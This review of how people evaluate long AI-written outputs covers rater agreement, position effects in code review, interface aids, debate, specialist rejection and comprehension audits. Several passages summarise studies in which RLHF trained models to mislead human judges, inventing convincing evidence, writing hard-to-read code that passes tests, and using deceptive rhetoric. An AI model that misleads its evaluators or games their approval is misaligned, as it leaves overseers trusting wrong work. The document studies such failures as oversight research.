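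### Comparing complete pieces of work

GDPval is closer to ordinary ranking, because its experts judged complete pieces of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes needed to do it. Part of that time goes into understanding the request and its reference files (one task had 38). An expert who ranks several outputs together does this only once.

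Reviewing and redoing the work also used up most of the time that AI saved. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a professional, but this advantage fell to 1.12 times when the researchers added the time for an expert to review the work and for a professional to do the task whenever GPT-5's version wasn't better.

The experts' agreement rate was 71%. The researchers counted half an agreement when one expert called a tie and another picked a winner. Two people answering at random would score 50% if they never called a tie, and 56% if they chose win, tie and loss equally often. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, experts may agree less often even if they check just as carefully. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

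Like InstructGPT's agreement rates, GDPval's has no breakdown by the number of outputs ranked.

Later tests that build on GDPval have changed who judges the work or what they judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an AI judge for its comparisons and checked 32 of its verdicts against those of human experts. They agreed on 23 (72%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. *MKA* (2026) had experts judge each piece of work against separate pass-or-fail criteria, and they gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. Narrow questions leave much less room for disagreement than an overall preference, which in GDPval also reflected structure, style and relevance. But near-perfect agreement on the criteria doesn't prove that they cover everything important.

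### Defects in files shown later

Research on code review gives the clearest experimental evidence of how an error's position affects whether people find it. Programmers often submit changes to several files together in a pull request, and review tools usually list the files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people, about two-thirds of them software developers, reviewed five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers randomized which bug came first for each person.

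One bug left customers at membership level 2 without the 10% discount described in the accompanying documentation. The other, a missing "break" command, doubled the shipping cost for UK customers.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

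Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. The researchers report that the odds of finding the bug were 64% lower when it came last. Odds are the ratio of finds to misses, so the chance of finding it fell by less, about 41%.

Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Yet about three-quarters of them said that file position hadn't affected whether they found each bug, so asking raters is unlikely to reveal position effects.

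The five files contained at most 315 lines, and reviewers worked at their own pace, so attention can fall without a very long text or a deadline. Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so the drop might be larger among less careful reviewers. Because the five files belonged to one change, the experiment shows what can happen within one long output and is only indirect evidence about a rater who compares five competing outputs.

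In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for similar effects in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Files at the top of the list were part of a later bug fix 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files in thirtieth place. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, adding ten files would reduce the odds by about 60%.

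These are correlations. Alphabetical order groups files by folder, so later files may contain different kinds of code, and a later bug fix doesn't prove that the original reviewer missed anything. Pull requests with around ten files had the lowest bug rate, lower than that of very small ones, which doesn't fit a rule that more material always makes review worse.

Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix. This may be because reviewers comment most on code that is already troublesome. Comment counts are therefore a weak measure of how well people have checked a change, so the falling comment rates that Bodkin and colleagues found in AI projects may not mean that people are checking changes less carefully.

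### Training can make errors harder to find

If raters miss certain errors, training on their verdicts may teach a model to make more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which.

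The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a person who reads 240 words a minute can read only about a fifth of a passage that long in the time allowed. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

The researchers used these time-limited verdicts to evaluate the models, not to train them. For the questions, they trained one model on verdicts from people with no time limit and another on Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people often check code this way.

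| What the training rewarded | Rise in how often people approved outputs | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models little or no better at the tasks. People put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds, compared with 540). When a model was trained on verdicts that people gave without a time limit, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

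The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied more on tests, and some faulty programs passed every test people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from what was rewarded, not from the training method itself.

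People in this experiment saw one output at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing several would have exposed the errors. Seeing a correct answer beside a wrong one might prompt a rater to check where the two answers differ. But if all the outputs come from the same trained model, they may all contain mistakes that raters tend to miss.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why the model trained on Arena votes rose 9.4 points in approval while falling 1.8 in correctness. It argues that a flawed reward can push a model into a different style of behavior instead of making it only slightly worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements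 chosen to mislead. These results measure misleading language, so they don't directly show that people believed more false claims.

### How rarely studies describe their design

Results on long outputs are hard to combine because many studies report little about how people judged the outputs. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate long-form text. The reviewers looked for 20 details of each study's design and counted any mention, however brief. They would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of the details, but the median paper reported seven.

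| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of people judging | 77% |
| Instructions for judging | About 50% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence levels | 9% |

None of the papers used a power analysis, a calculation of how many judgments a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had three judges and 170 texts. Only 3% of the papers, eight or nine, asked people to rank outputs, while 22% used pairwise comparisons. Even if all eight or nine documented their rankings well, they would provide little evidence about how the number of outputs affects people.

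The review defines long-form text broadly, including dialogue and summaries but excluding code and translation, so its figures don't describe studies of 5,000-word reports in particular. Mei and colleagues also warn that researchers increasingly use human verdicts to test AI judges. If the people missed errors, an AI judge that makes the same mistakes will appear more accurate than one that finds the errors.

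### Time, expertise and the number of outputs

A rater may miss an error because they have too little time, don't know the subject well enough, or have too many outputs to keep track of. The studies of experts and time-limited judges don't fully isolate any of these causes.

Wen and colleagues changed the model but kept the time limit the same. They found that people can become easier to mislead even with no less time, but they didn't test how many more errors people would find with an extra hour. Measuring the effect of time would require giving similar people different time limits for the same outputs.

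*DeepFact* gives strong evidence that expertise isn't enough, since specialists missed many errors in reports on their own subjects. But it had no non-specialist group, so it can't show how much expertise helped. The only evidence on that comes from the pilot study, where even a small change of topic seemed to make people slower and less accurate.

There isn't even indirect evidence of this kind for the number of outputs. GDPval's experts ranked sets of different sizes, but the researchers didn't test the effect of set size. The code review experiment tested the effect of a file's position within one piece of work, and it always used five files.

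The effect of having more outputs is also hard to separate from the effect of having less time for each. A rater with two hours can spend all of it on one report, or 30 minutes on each of four. If they miss more errors with four, the shorter time per report could fully explain it. Allowing eight hours for the four reports removes that difference but makes the rater more tired. To isolate the effect of the number of outputs, researchers could give two groups of specialists the same time per report. One group would check a report as part of a ranking, and the other, equally tired, would check it after unrelated reports.

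## Ways to lighten the task, and what each costs

Developers can ask raters a simpler question, change how the text appears on screen, provide AI help or divide the work among several people. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but mostly with two outputs or with short texts. Nobody knows how much they would help someone ranking four long reports, though their drawbacks are easier to work out.

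### Asking a simpler question

Suppose four outputs are ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a rater judges them without mistakes. Each format rules out a different number of the 24 possible orders.

| What the rater does | Pairs settled | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best (A) | 3 of 6 | 6 |
| Ranks A, B and C but answers "I don't know" for D | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| Runs a knockout (A beats B, C beats D, then A beats C) | 4 of 6 | 3 |
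| Picks the best and the worst (A and D) | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| Ranks all four but ties B with C | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| Ranks all four | 6 of 6 | 1 |

In a knockout, the rater only has to keep two outputs in mind at a time. With four 1,500-word outputs, the three comparisons take 37.5 minutes if the rater rereads both outputs each time, compared with up to 62 minutes for a full sort. The main drawback is that a knockout can misidentify the second-best output. If B loses to A in the first round, C can reach the final and look second best even though B is better.

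A knockout can still be a good way to find the winner. In the earlier Plackett–Luce example, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a consistency of 1, a rater who compares all four outputs at once chooses A as the best 64% of the time. When the same rater runs a knockout with random first-round pairings, A wins about 69% of the time. The gain would be larger if people judge more consistently when they see only two outputs.

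The rater could also compare each new output with the current favorite, as the wine tasters seem to have done. This requires reading only one new text at a time, but how much the rater learns depends on the order of the outputs. With four outputs, three comparisons reveal the whole ranking if the outputs arrive from worst to best, but only the winner if the best one comes first. People's reluctance to give up a favorite would also help whichever output came first.

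Picking the best and worst of four outputs settles five of the six pairs, and the rater doesn't have to order the middle two, where differences may be small. The method helps less with longer lists. Among nine outputs, it settles only 15 of the 36 pairs. In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad found that picking the best and worst gave more reliable results than a rating scale for the same number of judgments, but their raters were judging how positive words and short phrases were. A rater with four reports would still have to read all of them to know which was worst.

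### Ties and "I don't know"

In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020), professional translators and other bilingual people compared human and machine translations of news stories, sentence by sentence. Between English and German, the translators called a tie on 28% of sentences and the other bilinguals on 21%. Between English and Russian, the figures were 23% and 19%. Toral left ties out of the significance tests, as OpenAI left them out of InstructGPT's training data, so allowing ties can reduce the usable verdicts by a quarter. A tie may mean that the rater compared two outputs carefully and found them equal, or that the rater wanted to move on.

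Toral's evaluators could also skip a sentence they couldn't rank, but only when strictly necessary. The totals for these two language pairs imply that they skipped about 1% of sentences. Raters of long outputs may have more reason to skip. If a rater hasn't properly read D and ranks it at random, on average half of the three pairs that include D will be wrong. Answering "I don't know" keeps those pairs out of the training data. But raters paid per task could give that answer to avoid reading the longest outputs, and developers would then have the fewest judgments on the outputs that most need checking.

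### Breaking two responses into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a screen that breaks responses into single claims. GPT-4 splits each sentence, so "he has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the request, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter gray. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses. The rater can still read the original text or hide the claims.

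The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person compared five pairs of responses on the new screen and five on an ordinary one, choosing the more helpful response in each pair. Accuracy rose from 61.6% on the ordinary screen to 66.3% on the new one, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who reported complete certainty.

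Accuracy here means matching the preference recorded in a public dataset, so the experiment measures agreement with earlier raters. A gain of 4.7 points is about one extra match in every 21 comparisons, for about six more minutes of work. That could be worthwhile for training data, but the experiment used only ten pairs. Shi and colleagues had also removed questions that required specialist knowledge and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, both of which are common in comparisons of research reports.

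In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the gray shading. Each version received only 108 verdicts, so the largest gap is about four verdicts.

Shi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that people might analyze the claims without reading the text as a whole. The shading also leaves part of the judgment to an AI model. If the model wrongly scores a claim as irrelevant, the rater is more likely to skim it and miss any mistake it contains.

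### Highlighting differences among many outputs

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) tested highlighting with more outputs. Their software showed responses in a grid and could highlight identical phrases, unusual words, or sentences similar in wording and position across responses. The 24 participants, all graduate students, also worked with a plain list.

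In the first task, participants saw nine rewrites of an email. They had three minutes to pick the one closest to what they would send, then two minutes to edit it. The software made no significant difference to how long they took or how satisfied they were with the result. Some liked seeing every email at once, while others found it overwhelming. The researchers suspect the task was too easy, since people could read all nine emails in a few minutes.

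In the second task, participants had ten minutes to list as many differences as they could between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, based on 25 responses from each. They found significantly more differences with the software than with the plain list, and worked longer on average (9.7 minutes compared with 8.8). People who worked longer also found more differences, so the software may have helped partly by keeping them interested. They reported no difference in cognitive load between the two.

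One participant stopped reading a sentence when its highlight color showed that it resembled an earlier one. Skipping similar sentences saves time, but readers can miss small, important changes. In a separate case study, a participant who worked on trademark law used the highlighting to look for changed adjectives in otherwise similar sentences, because one adjective could affect whether two trademarks might be confused. The software highlighted nothing in a set of stories and poems that varied too much. Research reports from different systems may have the same problem, since they rarely have matching sentences in the same places.

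*Evalet* (2025) extracts fragments from many outputs and groups them by what they do under each criterion. This could bring together related passages that use different words, but the rater would then see them out of context.

Finding differences is only part of ranking. A rater who learns that only one of four reports mentions a side effect still has to decide whether the side effect is real and whether it matters.

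### Segments or the whole document

*Calpric* (Qiu, Lie and Austin, 2023) compared three ways of showing privacy policies to online workers, who had to identify each policy's terms on collecting, sharing or storing personal data. Some workers saw the full document, some saw paragraphs, and others saw short segments that software had selected as relevant.

| What workers saw | Correct labels | Minutes for 20 labels |
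|---|---|---|
| Full document | 55% | 90 |
| Paragraphs | 63% | 46.5 |
| Selected segments | 78% | 21 |

Workers with the full document also had to find the relevant sentences themselves, so the differences aren't due to length alone. Some searched for keywords instead of reading the policy. Others stopped partway through the sentence "We do not track your location unless we have your opt-in consent" and recorded that the app didn't track location. The test covered only three policies.

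The software added neighboring sentences when they seemed to belong to the same topic. This helps explain why segments did better than paragraphs, since important information sometimes crossed a paragraph break. But even a well-chosen segment can't show a conflict with another part of the document. Qiu and colleagues examined 115 policies and found contradictory labels in 12% of them. In some policies, for example, the company denied collecting a type of data and later said it would share that data if the law required. A worker who saw only one of those passages could label it correctly without knowing about the contradiction.

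Translation researchers instead showed raters more text at once. In 2019, raters for the WMT contest saw a document one sentence at a time, scored each sentence, and then scored the whole document. In 2020, raters did all the scoring on one screen that showed the full document. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues compared the two years in *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021). They found that scoring 200 sentences took 111 minutes with the new screen, 68% longer than the 66 minutes it took with the old one.

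Raters' agreement on the document scores rose from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.33, counting two scores within 15 points of each other as agreement. Their agreement on the average of the sentence scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. Grundkiewicz and colleagues still favor the full-document screen, partly because the sentence scores and document scores matched more closely. But in both years raters agreed more on the average of the sentence scores than on the document scores, probably because random errors partly cancel out in an average.

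The texts and translation systems changed between the two years, so the screen may not explain all of the differences. Raters with the full document changed only 1.9% of their sentence scores, although they could revise them until they had finished the document.

The two studies are consistent if the right amount of text depends on the question. One or two sentences may be enough to show whether an app shares location data, while choosing the right translation of a word can depend on an earlier paragraph. In a research report, a rater can check a quoted figure from a short passage but has to read much more to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

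### Written critiques and other AI advice

An AI model can critique each output and point out possible mistakes. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to do this for code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a rater into rejecting good code. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

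AI help can also improve legal document review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers checked details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. In a sample of 204, the assistant maintained or improved precision (the share of positive findings that were correct) on all seven requirements and recall (the share of true cases found) on six. Recall fell on the seventh, which an average across all the requirements would have hidden. Accuracy rose most where the assistant alone was much better than unaided people.

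People can also accept bad advice, as *DeepFact*'s experts sometimes did when an AI agent wrongly disagreed with them. Critiques also add reading time. Four critiques of 300 words each add five minutes, not counting the time spent checking their claims.

How the help is presented affects how much people trust it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant for sentences that they judged more accurately than the AI did. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. Showing evidence without a verdict therefore seems safer, though it leaves raters with more work.

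### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to help the judge recognize mistakes they couldn't find alone, because each model can point out the other's. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

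The 60% comes from people who had neither the story nor any help, so the experiment doesn't show that a debate is better than reading the text. In an earlier experiment, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people a single argument for each of two answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments didn't improve accuracy. The format of a debate and the judge's access to reliable quotations may therefore matter a lot.

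Researchers often test debate with a weaker AI model in place of a human judge because the model is cheaper. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and such models respond differently to debate. If the model doesn't correct itself when a person would, these tests could underestimate how much debate helps people.

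Debate works most naturally with two positions. Covering every pair of four outputs would take six debates, and the rater would have to read them all. A knockout would take only three, but wouldn't fully rank the outputs. A debate about which report is better also involves more than a debate about a question with one right answer, because the debaters can disagree about how much each strength or fault should count.

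### Screening outputs before people see them

Screening saves the most reading. If an AI judge cuts nine 1,500-word outputs to four, a single reading takes 25 minutes instead of 56. But if the judge discards the best output in one set out of ten, the rater can't choose it in those sets and has no way of noticing the mistake. A developer could measure how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the discarded outputs, though the extra reading would use up some of the time saved.

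In a related method, *Human-AI Complementarity* kept the AI's ratings where the AI was confident and had people rate the remaining sentences. This uses people's time well if the AI's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. The danger is that when the AI is confident but wrong, no person checks its rating.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem about AI-written safety research. An agent could select a few key papers for people to assess, which would leave them with less evidence to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers were important. They also warn that AI systems with shared weights or training data tend to make related mistakes, so an AI judge may approve an output because the judge has the same blind spot as the model that wrote it.

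### Letting specialists rule answers out

There may be no single rater who knows enough to judge a report that covers several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only what they can rule out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart condition.

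Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with one specialist for each option. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. If the answer is no, the option becomes a rejection. The more often an AI system avoids rejected options, the more accurate it probably is. With M options:

estimated accuracy = (M − 1) × share of rejected options avoided − (M − 2)

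Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the rejected one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, because a system that is wrong on 30% of questions will pick the rejected option in a third of those cases, or 10% of all questions.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them:

rejections needed = (1 + (M − 2) / accuracy) × number of correct answers they replace

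For the same system, replacing 100 known answers takes about 386 rejections. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 7,100. The method therefore needs the most rejections when there are many specialties and the system performs badly.

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern. On a medical exam, estimates from 300 rejections averaged 92.67%, almost identical to the 92.66% from the full answer key. The typical error of one estimate was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary answers. On a test that sorted Japanese companies into 16 industries, the typical error was 16.5 points with rejections and 7.1 with ordinary answers, even though there were 15 times as many rejections. Combining both kinds of label reduced the error to about 6.5 points.

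The researchers generated the rejections from answer keys, so the experiments test the mathematics but not the specialists. Real specialists might be unsure, make mistakes or disagree about where their fields end. Yin and colleagues discuss these problems and point to existing methods for handling some of them.

The formula also doesn't carry over directly to ranking reports, because it assumes that exactly one option is correct. All four reports might contain serious mistakes, or none might. A statistician could still reject one report for a faulty analysis, and a lawyer another for misreading a statute. That would narrow the choice to two, but it wouldn't show which was better or whether either was sound.

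### Testing whether people understand what they approve

To address a different weakness of human approval, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research have to explain it to independent auditors. The auditors choose a piece of work, study it and call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one person on the team must understand each important aspect of the work, though nobody has to explain parts of a model's behavior that researchers in the field don't understand.

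A team that fails can't release anything that depends on the work until it fixes the gap. The proposal says failures shouldn't affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on sampling. If the team's understanding is inadequate for a share f of its work, the chance that n random audits will find at least one failure is:

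P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If f is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance, and a lab that held only 17 would have a 42% chance of passing them all. Good results from a few audits can therefore rule out widespread problems but not occasional ones.

Audits penalize people who approve the work without reading it, but they don't make it easier to read, and they take up time for both the team and the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried them in a real lab and that the grading standards need refinement. Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access may also hesitate to fail it. A more basic limit is that someone can understand a piece of research well and still miss a mistake in it.

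A developer could adapt the idea to ranking by asking raters a few unannounced questions about one of the outputs, especially its later sections. This would help identify rankings based on skimming. The developer would have to vary which sections the questions cover, because raters could otherwise learn to read only the parts they are usually asked about.

### Errors between the parts

Several of these remedies split a long task into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why this may not be enough. The first is that some of the parts may still be hard to judge. For example, to assess whether a new AI system secretly pursues its own goals, someone may have to decide how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. This question is smaller than whether the new system is safe, but experts could still disagree on it.

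Second, people can judge every part reasonably and still combine the judgments wrongly. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time can't tell how many others share its assumption.

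Three sections of a report may seem to support a conclusion independently when they all draw on one unreliable dataset. Raters who each check one section could approve all three, and adding up their verdicts would count the same evidence three times. To catch this, someone has to compare the sections, which brings back some of the reading and memory load that splitting the report was meant to remove.

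Bowkis and colleagues still see a use for splitting tasks when people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, though nobody yet knows how often that is true of difficult research. They suggest testing the method on tasks that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't. Researchers could split such a task for the non-experts, combine their verdicts and check the result against the experts' answer.
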